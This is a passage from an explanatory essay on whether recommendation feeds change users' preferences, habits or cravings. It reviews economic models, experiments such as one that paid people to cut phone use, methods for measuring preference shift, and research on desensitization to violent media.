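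Such predictions may make the theory useful to economists, but they don't help anyone deny that feeds change preferences. The adapting user in the earlier toy model comes to choose differently from the same options. That is a preference shift even if, as Stigler and Becker could say, the user always wanted the same amount of stimulation and adaptation only raised the intensity needed to provide it. Only the narrower claim, that the feed has learned the user's tastes and the user would choose as before, contradicts the view that optimization changes what people want.

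Stigler and Becker's theory also bears on whether such a shift leaves people worse off. They argue that someone who takes heroin after accurately foreseeing its effects is better off than if they had been stopped. People who open a feed can rarely make that kind of forecast, because they do not know what it will show them or how they will adapt.

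## The view that habits and cravings change more than tastes

On the third view, repeated use mainly strengthens habits and cravings, while enjoyment and considered judgment stay the same or decline. People can come to use a feed far more than they once did without enjoying it more or thinking it a better use of an evening, and many want a lock on the app. The other two views don't explain this well. If the feed had changed people's tastes, they should be content with the new amount, and if it had only found tastes they already had, they should have no reason to want a lock.

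### Wanting more without liking more

Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking grew out of a failed prediction about rats. In the 1980s most researchers believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so researchers can judge liking from their faces, separately from how hard they will work for food. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas. They never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still showed normal pleasure when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths.

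From this and other findings, Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting rather than liking. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues, and the change can last for years after they stop. The resulting urges come in bursts and depend on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke.

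In the oldest psychological sense of the word, a habit is an automatic response to a situation, and it appears most readily when attention is elsewhere. Robinson and Berridge repeat the story of a man who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a good way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that the man was smoking. Someone who picks up a phone to check the time and ends up in a feed has this kind of habit, while someone who borrows a friend's phone to look at the feed has a craving.

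It is uncertain how far the theory applies beyond drugs. Robinson and Berridge now think that some people become sensitized to gambling, food or sex without taking any drug. They also point to Parkinson's patients on medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors, up to 45 percent of whom may develop strong new urges, sometimes for gambling, shopping or the Internet. These urges show that people can crave ordinary activities when a drug has altered their dopamine system, but they don't show that the activities can alter it on their own. The theory also concerns a vulnerable minority. Only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, so it would be surprising if a feed sensitized most of its users.

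Wanting is also hard to measure in people. File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”*, surveyed 749 adults about activities they felt they had overdone, including social media. Participants imagined themselves about to start and rated how good they would feel (liking) and how much willpower they would need to resist (wanting). Heavier users reported more wanting but not more liking. However, the survey compared different people at one time, so strong urges may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, self-reports of wanting probably reflect how pleasant people expect something to be. Inferring wanting from behavior has a different problem. According to *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs*, it confounds the motive with the behavior the motive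 is supposed to explain. For example, if researchers measure wanting by the hours people spend on a feed, they can't then use wanting to explain those hours.

Reaction times avoid some of these problems. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2022), 411 young adults pressed keys to move toward or away from app logos. They tended strongly to approach social media logos. Those with a stronger tendency checked their accounts more often but did not report more problematic use, so an automatic pull toward these apps seems to be common and often harmless.

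Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence that wanting and liking can change independently. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found that chatbots designed to seek a relationship became less appealing over four weeks, while users' attachment to them grew.

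### A stock of past use

Economists can describe habits without any theory of the brain. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 model of addiction, past use raises the value of present use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, express this with a habit stock s, which grows with use x and decays over time:

next s = ρ(s + x),

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share that carries over to the next period. For a person who does not plan ahead, use in any period is then

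x = b + λs,

where b is what the person would use with no history and λ is the extra use that each unit of stock brings.

A large habit stock makes the next hour more valuable, as consumption capital does for Stigler and Becker's music lover, but it can leave the person better or worse off overall. The music lover is probably glad to have built it up, while a smoker may get more out of a cigarette than a non-smoker would and still wish never to have started. In Becker and Murphy's version, people foresee these effects and take up a habit only if it seems worth having, so habit formation alone is not a sign that anything has gone wrong. The third view also requires a conflict between what people do in the moment and what they would choose on reflection.

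### How engagement can rise while value falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this conflict as one between two selves. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a reflective self decides whether to open the app and whether to leave it once the impulsive self no longer wants to continue. They count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's value.

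The user watches one item after another. Each is worth v on average to the reflective self and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it. On average it therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each.

But each item also has a chance p of hooking the impulsive self, which moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Once the reflective self has had enough, the user stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average and loses W on each. Adding the two phases gives

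average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and that the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement triples while value falls to zero, and then the user abruptly quits, which never happens in the earlier toy model of a feed that follows its user. Session length keeps rising until the user quits, so it gives the platform no warning.

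Suppose the platform improves its content instead, so that p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.8. The average session again lasts five items, but its value is 10 instead of 1. The platform can't use session length to distinguish the two cases. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform's only aim is to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it treats long sessions as a sign of satisfaction.

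Moreish content is not always bad in this model. If the items that hook people are also more enjoyable, value can rise with p before it falls. Engagement can also diverge from value when no impulse is involved, for example if a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Only the content changes in this example, not the user, so even users' regret about the time they spend is weak evidence that a feed has changed them. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out how past use affects later value, and they assume that users can accurately judge whether a visit will be worthwhile.

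### An experiment on habit and self-control

Allcott and colleagues combine the habit stock with a conflict of this kind. In their model, people deciding in the moment whether to use an app act as if it were worth more to them than they would have judged in advance. The researchers call this difference temptation. They measured both temptation and habit in an experiment that ran from March to July 2020.

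The researchers recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use, and analyzed data from 1,933 who completed the study. An app on each person's Android phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Average use at the start was 153 minutes a day, including 44 minutes in browsers, so the measure covers more than social media.

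To test for habit, they offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39 percent reduction. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that.

The habit stock accounts for this pattern. Allcott and colleagues estimate that ρ is about 0.3 and λ about 1.15. The 56-minute cut lowers the next period's stock by 0.3 × 56 = 16.8, which lowers use by 1.15 × 16.8, or about 19 minutes. In the period after that, the stock is lower by 0.3 × (16.8 + 19.3) = 10.8, and use is lower by about 12 minutes. The researchers fitted ρ and λ to these same results, so the match is not an independent test. The persistence could also have other causes, such as online friendships that lapse when people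 neglect them.

Participants predicted the lasting effect fairly well but hardly acted on it. They knew three weeks ahead that the payments were coming, and cutting down early would have made the paid weeks easier. Their early reduction was only about 12 percent as large as the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits, which counts against Becker and Murphy's view that people plan their habits carefully.

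To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60 percent of participants an optional tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Over 12 weeks, the tool lowered use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, though about half of that time moved to other apps on the phone. In the final weeks, 78 percent still had limits tight enough to restrict their earlier level of use. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

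Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. They treat the tool's effect in its first three weeks, about 24 minutes a day, as the direct effect of temptation. They reason that lower use would weaken the habit and so reduce use further, until the total reduction was about twice the direct effect.

The doubling is the weakest step. If habits amplify temptation, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that motivation to use the tool may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Without the doubling, the share would be about 16 percent. But they also assumed that the limits removed all temptation, which would understate the share if some temptation remained, and most of their alternative assumptions give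 a share above 31 percent.

The experiment measured minutes of use but not what people watched, so it gives no evidence about whether their content became more intense. It also gives little sign that the extra use made people unhappy. Participants paid to cut down reported better concentration but no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), the economists still rely on the 2020 data and note that short-form video has grown dramatically since. They also stress that the effect of self-control problems varies widely, adding less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

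Regretted use may also have a different explanation. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) find that some people who would prefer a platform not to exist stay on it because leaving would cut them off from others. This can explain why people resent a platform, but it does not easily explain why they would pay to restrict their own use while everyone else keeps using the platform.

### What this view predicts

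On this view, offering people the same menu before and after months of use may give different results depending on whether they are choosing for now or for later. A viewer might pick an intense clip to watch now but mild ones for next Tuesday evening. If months of use change only the choice for now, the viewer's cravings have changed more than their considered preferences. Neither choice should change if feeds only uncover stable tastes, and both should change if feeds alter tastes thoroughly.

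If this view is right, people will also pay for limits on their own use, use can grow while pleasure stays flat, and removing cues such as notifications will reduce use even if the content remains as good. The experiment with limits supports the prediction that people will pay. The evidence on pleasure comes mainly from studies of drugs and from surveys with the weaknesses described above.

This view explains heavier use better than it explains a shift to stronger content. A habit stock measured in minutes grows just as fast on mild clips as on violent ones. One possible link comes from Robinson and Berridge, who suggest that drug users may raise their dose because they have become tolerant of its unpleasant effects, even if the pleasure has not declined. Similarly, a viewer who no longer finds gore sickening might watch more of it without enjoying milder material any less. This is only an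 analogy, and it depends on whether viewers become desensitized in this way.

### Whether a lasting habit is simply a preference

An economist might object that a lasting habit that determines what a person picks is simply a preference. The objection is partly right, since a feed that builds a strong enough habit has changed what its user would choose now. The third view adds little for people who are content with the result, such as the 42 percent in the experiment who said they used their phones the right amount.

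The others reply that the objection leaves out half of the evidence. Setting a limit is also a choice, and people gave up money to keep that option. Someone who opens the app tonight and blocks it for tomorrow has made two conflicting choices, and calling only one of them a preference does not remove the conflict. Choosing to indulge a craving also does not show that the craving is an ordinary taste. Robinson and Berridge write that a strong craving "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it".

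It is harder to say which choice should count. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, but a person planning next week may undervalue the fun of an idle evening. The demand for limits was also modest, since $4.20 over three weeks is 20 cents a day, and only 5 percent of people in the initial sample already used an app to restrict their phones.

The distinction between habits and tastes no longer holds if people's considered preferences eventually change to match their habits. After several years of heavy use, a person may stop wishing to cut down, and what they choose for now will again match what they choose for later. Their considered preferences will then have changed too, as the first view claims. The distinction may also fail for teenagers because, as Allcott and colleagues note, they may not yet have stable long-run preferences about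 social media for a habit to conflict with.

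## How a change in preference is measured

Viewing records can't settle the dispute between the three views, partly because the options change. Even when the options stay the same, people's choices can change for reasons other than preference. Suppose Carla picks one horror clip in ten in January and four in ten in June, from the same selection. She may have a habit of tapping the first clip in the row, which is now usually horror. She may be tired in June and in the mood for something loud, or she may have learned that a director she admires makes horror films. Her preference has shifted only if she would still choose more horror in June with the same clip order, mood and knowledge of the films as in January.

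Knowledge is the hardest of these to hold fixed. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* interprets Russell as claiming that algorithms change what people want even when their information stays the same. A researcher could tell everyone about the director before the test, but people can learn what horror is like to watch only by watching it, so most experiments measure some mixture of learning and changed taste.

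People may also choose things to influence what the algorithm shows them later. Cen and Ilyas (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and gave participants different information about how it would use their behavior. The information changed how long people listened and how they responded to songs. Someone who skips a song they enjoy, to avoid getting more like it, leaves a misleading record of their taste. A good test therefore takes place outside the feed, and participants know that their answers won't affect what they see later.

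### The same menu before and after

The most direct design is the same-menu test, which offers people the same options before and after a period of exposure. In a hypothetical experiment, people choose between intense and mild clips, and 30 percent of their choices are intense. After three months on a personalized feed, they choose from the same options again, and 42 percent of their choices are intense.

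But the 12 extra points could come from the season, the news or practice with the test. If both tests use the same clips, people may also avoid the ones they remember. Researchers can use two matched sets of clips and randomize which set each person sees first. They can also spread each test over several days, so that one bad mood has less effect on the result.

Random error can also look like a change in preference. Psychologists found this in a long dispute over whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the choice also reveals what people already preferred. Suppose someone values two songs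 at 6 and 4 but carelessly rates both 5. They will probably choose the song they value at 6. If they rate more carefully the second time, the ratings will differ by two points even though their taste hasn't changed.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, replied that Chen and Risen's proof is wrong in general, though it can be rescued in a particular case. They added that the ratings also move apart after blind choices, which can't reveal a preference. Lee and Holyoak (2024) take the middle position that such artifacts can explain some of the observed effects. Researchers studying feeds should therefore be careful about how they select participants. If they recruit people *because* those people chose few intense clips on the first test, some will have chosen fewer than usual that day, and the group's share of intense clips will tend to rise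 on the second test even if nobody uses a feed.

### Comparison with a random feed

A control group deals with the season, the news and practice. Suppose the researchers randomly assign half the participants to a feed that picks clips at random, and that this group's share of intense choices goes from 30 to 34 percent. The personalized feed then has an effect of

(42 − 30) − (34 − 30) = 8 percentage points.

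A random feed, however, shows people things they would never have picked, and if exposure makes people like things more, the feed itself may have caused some of the control group's 4 points. People also use a random feed less. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that random recommendations would lower engagement on Netflix by 16 percent, and that recommending whatever is most popular would lower it by 12 percent. The two groups would therefore differ in how much they watched as well as in what they watched. If some people quit the random feed altogether, those who remain may no longer be comparable with the other group. Measuring the effect of having a feed at all would require a third group without one.

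The length of the experiment also matters. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which the effects of changing the number of advertisements were sometimes more than twice as large after a year as after two months. If tastes change at a similar pace, even a three-month experiment could miss much of the effect.

### A break before retesting

Because habituation fades with rest, some of the 8-point gap may be temporary. To find out, the researchers give both groups identical feeds for a month and test them again. If the gap has shrunk to 3 points, 5 of the 8 points were temporary.

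*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google used this design to test whether people who see poor search advertisements learn to ignore all of them. Two groups saw different versions of the results page, typically for about three months, and then both saw the same version. Any difference in clicking after the switch had to come from what the groups had seen earlier. The effects on phones were large enough that Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years. This is good evidence that what a company shows people can change how they respond to it later, but ignoring advertisements is closer to habituation than to a new taste.

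The drawback is that researchers learn nothing until the treatment ends. To get results sooner, Google drew a new group each day from users who normally saw the old version, showed them the new one for that day, and compared them with people who had been seeing it for weeks. Both groups see the same page that day, so the difference between them shows how much the long-exposed users have changed. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) credits this as the first experimental design made specifically to infer long-term results from such comparisons. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a method used at Microsoft that needs no special group. It tracks how the gap between two ordinary groups changes over time, but a seasonal effect can look like a change in users.

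Both groups in the invented experiment need to see the same clips during the month, not just use the same software, because a personalized feed's recommendations depend on each user's history. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that after a temporary campaign, celebrity content's share of recommendations was up by 1.13 to 1.71 percent among users with moderate earlier exposure to it, and almost unchanged among those with the most. According to the paper, this pattern and changes across 38 categories are easier to explain by the recommender's learning than by users' habits.

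Even then, the remaining 3 points could reflect a habit, like the lower phone use that persisted after Allcott and colleagues stopped paying people to cut back. Asking people to choose clips for next week as well as for now would help distinguish a habit from a change in preference.

A gap of 3 points is also hard to detect. If each group has 1,000 people and each person chooses once, the margin of error on the gap is about 4 points either way. That is precise enough to detect the original 8-point gap but not to distinguish the remaining 3 points from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 3-point gap, researchers would need nearly 4,000 people in each group, or more choices from each person. A small experiment may therefore miss a lasting effect.

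### Ratings, prices and bodily responses

Researchers can also ask people how much they like what they see. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had people rate 50 comics on a nine-point scale, ten from each of five series. One group of 40 saw the series in rotation, while another group of 38 saw all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, but the average rating for three of the five series was higher in the rotating group, by up to 0.57 points.

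Liu and colleagues conclude that preferences can change in under half an hour. But satiation, which a rest might undo, could also explain the result, as could tiredness, since the second group saw some series only late in the session. The average also hid a difference between readers. Daily comics readers gave higher ratings when they saw a series all at once, while less frequent readers gave higher ratings when the series rotated, and both patterns held for all five series. If the difference is real, the same feed could raise one person's ratings and lower another's, but the subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each.

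Ratings depend on when researchers ask for them, because enjoyment in the moment and a later judgment need not agree. In the same study, people who chose their own comics gave slightly lower total ratings than people who got them from one of the algorithms. Yet afterward, 81 percent of those who chose their own said the sequence had captured their preferences well, compared with 75 percent of those who used an algorithm. The difference is small and the comparison exploratory. People may also use the rating scale differently over time. A viewer used to very intense clips might give a fairly intense one a 5 instead of the 8 they once gave it, and still choose it over everything milder.

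Asking what people would pay gives them a reason to answer carefully. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* reports three experiments with digital songs. Randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people would pay for a song, even after the researchers allowed for participants' existing preferences. The effect remained when participants had to listen to a sample before naming a price, so they weren't only using the recommendation to guess what an unheard song was like. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management, each extra star in the recommendation raised the price people would pay by 10 to 15 percent.

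A recommendation can influence a person's judgment without necessarily changing their taste. Someone who has just seen a high number may name a higher price for a song without liking it more, and an immediate test can't show whether they would still pay that price next week. Price is also an incomplete measure of preference on a free feed, because people may keep watching something they would pay to have blocked.

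Bodily measures don't rely on people's descriptions of themselves. Researchers can record heart rate, sweating or the movement of facial muscles while someone watches a clip. These measures suit questions about desensitization. But sweating shows arousal without showing whether the person is delighted or disgusted, and people who get used to the laboratory may react less to everything. A weaker reaction also doesn't show whether a person will seek stronger content, so researchers also need to test what people choose.

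### Estimating preference shifts from logs

Experiments like these are slow, and they expose people to a recommender before anyone knows what it does to them. Carroll, Russell and colleagues propose using existing logs to estimate a new recommender's effect before a company deploys it. The logs contain what each user saw and chose, but not their preferences, so the method has to infer them.

To do so, it assumes a rule that connects preferences to choices. If u stands for the user's current preferences and x for the features of a clip, the value of the clip to the user is u·x, a number that is larger the better the two match. Among clips that are equally available,

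the chance of choosing x is proportional to e^(β u·x),

where β sets how consistently people choose what they value most. If one clip is worth 1 to the user and another is worth 0, the user picks the better one 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 98 percent of the time when β is 4.

The log alone can't separate how much a user values a clip from how consistently they choose what they value. A user who picks a clip 98 percent of the time may value it four times as much as one who picks it 73 percent of the time, or may value it equally and choose more consistently. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume the choice rule is known, arguing that inferring preferences would otherwise be too difficult. In their tests, a moderately wrong rule did little harm to the results, but a less accurate rule made them worse.

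The method then has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on the logs to estimate each user's next preferences from past content and choices. Its estimates count as good if, combined with the choice rule, they predict what users actually chose.
2. Let the new recommender select content for a simulated user, have the network predict the choice, add both to the history, and repeat. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how preferences would move.
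3. Make the same forecast for a recommender that shows random content. Carroll and colleagues call the result the "natural" shift.
4. Penalize the new recommender, while training it, for moving users away from their starting preferences or from the natural shift.

The penalty compares what a clip is worth to the user as they now are with what it would have been worth to them otherwise. With equal weights, training on engagement and both penalties amounts to scoring each chosen clip by

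u·x + u₀·x + uₙ·x,

where u₀ is the user's starting preferences and uₙ is what they would have had under random content. Suppose one clip is worth 0.9 to a user whom the feed has changed, but 0.2 by their starting preferences and 0.1 by their natural ones, for a total of 1.2. A clip worth 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 scores 1.9 and wins, even though the user would now enjoy it less.

Carroll and colleagues tested this only on simulated users. They represented preferences as directions on a circle. Users' preferences started near 130 degrees, but users chose most consistently at 270 degrees, so a recommender was rewarded for moving them there, much as in Russell's argument about predictability. Random content mostly moved users toward 80 degrees. The table gives the average totals per user when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users and the researchers could see their true preferences.

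| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty achieved the most engagement, but the content its users chose had no value according to the preferences they started with. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. The paper calls this loss slight, but few companies would agree. The high combined scores of the penalized systems are less impressive than they look, because the researchers trained those systems on the same three quantities that make up the score.

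A more demanding test used the network's estimates in place of the true preferences and trained recommenders on the network's simulated users. The long-horizon system's true combined score was 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, while the network estimated 7.17 and 15.15. The network ranked the two systems correctly but gave the one without the penalty more than twice its true score, so a company relying on the estimate would have underestimated the harm.

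The 10,000 simulated histories were also unusually helpful because they included a lot of randomly chosen content, so the network was trained on users' responses to many different feeds. A real platform mostly shows people what it already predicts they will like. Sigerson and colleagues describe evidence that this difference matters. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, estimates from ordinary records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed statistical controls.

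Zielnicki and colleagues come closer to a test on real viewers. Their model of Netflix users also infers current preferences from viewing history, and they checked it against an experiment that randomly made some categories of title more or less prominent. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did watch, which supports its account of substitution between titles. But they were more interested in modeling how preferences evolve than in solving Heckman's problem of repeated choices, so the accuracy of these predictions doesn't show that the feed changed anyone's preferences.

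Using random content as the "natural" standard also treats any departure from it as suspect, even one the user would welcome. If a feed introduces someone to jazz and they come to love it, the feed is still penalized. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and present the standard as a cautious default. The standard also protects only the preferences people had when the logs began, which earlier recommenders may already have shaped, although they sketch a way to estimate users' earlier preferences.

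### Why the assumed law of change matters

Carroll and colleagues simulate users who adopt "convenient" preferences, meaning ones they expect the feed to satisfy. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) object that nobody had shown that this happens with recommenders. The objection applies more to Carroll and colleagues' results than to their method, because the directions in which the simulated users drifted depended on the assumed law of preference change, while the method tries to learn that law from data.

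Curmei and colleagues instead start from three effects known in psychology and write each as a rule for updating preferences. For the mere exposure effect the rule is

next u = u + γ(v − u),

where v is the content just shown and γ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the effect. Preferences move a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever the feed shows, whether or not the person enjoyed it. If γ is 0.1 and a viewer's interest in sports starts at 0 on a scale where sports content sits at 1, it rises to 0.1 after one clip, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten.

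In operant conditioning, people do more of what has rewarded them. In this version, preferences move toward content that turns out better than the person's recent average and away from content that is worse. The same ten sports clips could leave one viewer keen on sports and another averse to them, depending on what each expected.

Hedonic adaptation is the return of happiness to a baseline after a change. Here the rule is

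next u = u + γ(b − u),

where b is the person's baseline. The content doesn't appear in the formula, so no feed can have a lasting effect.

If a recommender keeps showing the same item, the three rules give very different results. Under mere exposure, the user's preferences settle on that item. Under operant conditioning, interest grows until the item is no longer better than expected, then collapses into boredom, and the cycle later repeats. Under hedonic adaptation, the user's preferences return to baseline. Curmei and colleagues know of no cycles like those predicted by their conditioning model in the psychological literature, and they see this as a reason to test the model against data.

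The measured effects cited are mostly small and short-lived. In one experiment on mere exposure, each additional showing raised the rated attractiveness of a product's shape by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the showing drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In studies of hedonic adaptation, by contrast, happiness with a sticker fell by 4.5 points out of 100 over three days, and ratings of images fell by between 1.75 and 7.75 points over six short viewings. The larger declines were about 12 points for paintings seen three times for 15 seconds, and 15 points for a song between its tenth second and the end of its first minute. None of the experiments lasted nearly as long as months of daily use, so they can't supply a value of γ for a feed.

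The assumed law of preference change also affects which recommender performs better. Curmei and colleagues simulated a feed that shows only content in the direction a user's preferences are already moving. With fixed preferences, it did worse than a standard recommender. Under mere exposure, it pushed users from one interest to the next, and so beat the standard recommender on both engagement and the diversity of content they consumed. A company that measured only engagement and diversity would count this as an improvement.

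In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 users simulated with language models saw only action and horror films. They tended to rate those genres higher as they scrolled, especially after more than 20 pages. The result resembles the mere-exposure effect, but it may reflect descriptions of people's behavior in the model's training data, and it is no substitute for measuring real people's preferences.

If the gap in choices tracks the gap in preferences, the data from the invented experiment can't show whether mere exposure or hedonic adaptation narrowed the gap. During the month on identical feeds, mere exposure moves both groups toward the same content, while hedonic adaptation moves them toward the same baseline. Under either law, the gap shrinks by the fraction γ with every clip and could fall from 8 points to 3. But if the groups spent that month with no feed at all, the gap would stay at 8 under mere exposure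 and shrink just as before under hedonic adaptation.

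## Does repeated exposure to violent media dull the response to it?

The worry about feeds begins with the claim that exposure dulls people's response to content. Researchers have tested this for decades with violent films and games, and they still disagree about the results. They also use the word "desensitization" for quite different findings. Repeated exposure may make someone flinch less at a stabbing scene they have already watched ten times, flinch less at a new violent film after watching a hundred others, or feel less when a neighbor gets hurt.

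Any of these could be true without the others. The most important question for feeds is whether dulling spreads from one violent clip to others. Dulling could drive escalation without weakening viewers' response to real suffering, although much of the public argument has been about that response.

### Films and film clips

The least controversial of these effects is that people respond less to the same clip when they see it repeatedly. This is ordinary habituation, like the weakening reactions to repeated pictures that Yartsev and colleagues found.

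To test whether a dulled response to one violent clip extends to others, researchers have to use different clips. In a short laboratory study, Kostas Fanti and colleagues (2009) showed students nine violent film scenes and nine comic ones, and asked how much they enjoyed the scenes and how much sympathy they felt for the victims of the violence. As the violent scenes went on, sympathy fell and enjoyment rose. Because the scenes differed, the change reflected a weaker response to violence in general, not just to one familiar image. The study is about as close as the research comes to scrolling through violent clips on a phone.

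Tiredness could explain some of the drop in sympathy, since anyone's attention may flag by the ninth scene, but it does not easily explain why enjoyment rose. The experiment was too short to show whether the students would have reacted normally to a violent scene the following week.

Daniel Linz, Edward Donnerstein and Steven Penrod (1984) showed men five feature films that contained violence against women, one a day. By the end, the men reported fewer negative emotions and rated the films as less violent and less degrading to women than they had at the start. They then watched a reenacted rape trial and judged the victim less severely injured than men who had seen no films did.

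Ratings of violence can fall without any dulling. A man who has seen four slasher films in four days may call the fifth fairly mild only because he compares it with the others. The drop in negative emotion is better evidence of dulling, and the judgments of the trial suggest that the effect spread beyond the films. In a similar experiment, however, Mullin and Linz (1995) found that this wider effect did not last. Three days after their last sexually violent film, men had less sympathy for victims of domestic violence than men who had seen no films, but after five days the difference had disappeared. Habituation predicts this kind of recovery after a rest. The result is less reassuring about people who watch violent clips every day, because they get no such rest.

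These experiments also leave out people who have chosen violent media for years. Barbara Krahé and colleagues (2011) asked 303 undergraduates about their media habits. Two weeks later, the students watched a violent film clip and either a sad or a funny one while the researchers measured their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Students who habitually saw more media violence had lower skin conductance during the violent clip and found it more pleasantly arousing. Their habits were unrelated to their arousal during the sad and funny clips, so being less excitable in general does not explain the difference.

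That last result is the study's main strength, because it links the weaker reaction specifically to violence. But heavy viewers reported as much anxiety during the violent clip as light viewers did, which fits poorly with the idea that exposure removes the unpleasant feelings violence normally causes. The comparison also can't establish cause, since students who had always found violence exciting may have watched more of it for that reason. And in this experiment a weaker bodily reaction was not associated with more aggressive thoughts or behavior, so even if exposure does dull the reaction, this may have few consequences for other people.

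*Repeated Exposure to Media Violence Is Associated with Diminished Response*, a brain imaging study, reports that activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, fell with repeated exposure to violent media but not to other equally arousing media. Earlier research had linked reduced activity in this network to poorer control over behavior, including aggression, so the finding has more to do with restraint than with how strongly people feel about what they see.

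### The minutes after a game

Much of the later research uses video games, in which players commit violence as well as watch it. In *The effect of video game violence on physiological desensitization* (Carnagey, Anderson and Bushman, 2007), students played one of eight violent or nonviolent games for 20 minutes, then watched a ten-minute tape of real violence while the researchers monitored their heart rate and skin conductance. Both were lower in the students who had played a violent game. CBS News reported a sample of 257 students, 124 of them men, and quoted the researchers as describing modern entertainment as "an effective systematic violence-desensitization tool".

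That is a lot to conclude from 20 minutes of play. The tape showed real violence, so the effect extended beyond the games' own imagery. But the students watched it on a screen, immediately after playing.

Other researchers record electrical activity from the scalp. One signal, the P3, appears about a third of a second after a person sees a picture, and is larger when the picture grabs their attention or upsets them. In *This is your brain on violent video games* (2011), people who had seldom played violent games had a smaller P3 in response to violent images after playing a violent game than after playing a nonviolent one. The change in the P3 also partly accounted for how aggressively they behaved afterward.

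*Desensitized gamers?* (Miedzobrodzka, van Hooff and colleagues, 2023) summarizes an earlier experiment by Ewa Miedzobrodzka's group that found something similar in young men. The men looked at photographs of hands, some of them in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger, before and after playing a violent game for 40 minutes. Before the session, men who never played violent games had a larger P3 to the painful photographs than to the harmless ones, but men who played them for more than eight hours a week did not. After the session, the P3 to painful photographs fell only in the men who never played violent games.

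The regular players may have already lost a response that the novices were beginning to lose, or they may have been different before they started playing. The novices' drop came immediately after play, so it may not be an early stage of a permanent change.

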